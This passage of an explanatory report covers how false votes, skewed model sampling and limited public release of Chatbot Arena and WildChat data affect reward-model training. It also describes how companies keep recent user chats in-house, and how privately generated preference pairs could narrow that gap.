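False votes do less harm to training data than to a ranking. A hundred of them would be 0.07% of the July 2025 release, too few to change a reward model much. Larger numbers could train it to favour one model's style, because dishonest voters choose a model regardless of what its answer contains. The release has no user identifiers, so a developer can't trace a dishonest voter from one session to the next. The proposed filter would be a poor remedy, since it deletes cases where a weaker model gave the better answer. Those cases train a reward model to score answers on their content instead of on which model wrote them.

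A vote between two unreleased models is still someone's judgement of two answers, so private testing doesn't corrupt the labels. The uneven choice of models matters more. Proprietary models supplied 54% to 70% of the data over the period that Singh and colleagues charted, so a reward model is trained most often on the styles of a few companies. A developer who trains on the votes also needs a test from another source, because a high score on Arena or Arena-Hard may only mean that the model has adapted to Arena's users.

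### Recent conversations stay inside companies

Companies that run chatbots can use their own customers' chats instead of publicly released data. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports on a study of privacy policies that found six leading US developers use customers' chats to improve their models. Only some let people opt out.

Outsiders have much less data. WildChat's more reliable conversations date from before September 2024, more than two years ago. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* studied Bing Copilot logs that couldn't be released, so others can check only the WildChat half of its work. LMSYS promised in 2024 to publish 20% of Arena's votes with their prompts and answers, but the July 2025 release is a tiny fraction of the votes the site has since collected. These older conversations are also less useful for predicting how new models will behave.

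A company could narrow the gap by running a method like DPPrefSyn on its own logs and publishing the preference pairs it produces. Outsiders could then train models on its users' preferences, but they still couldn't replay those users' requests to test a new model, because the prompts in the pairs come from public datasets.
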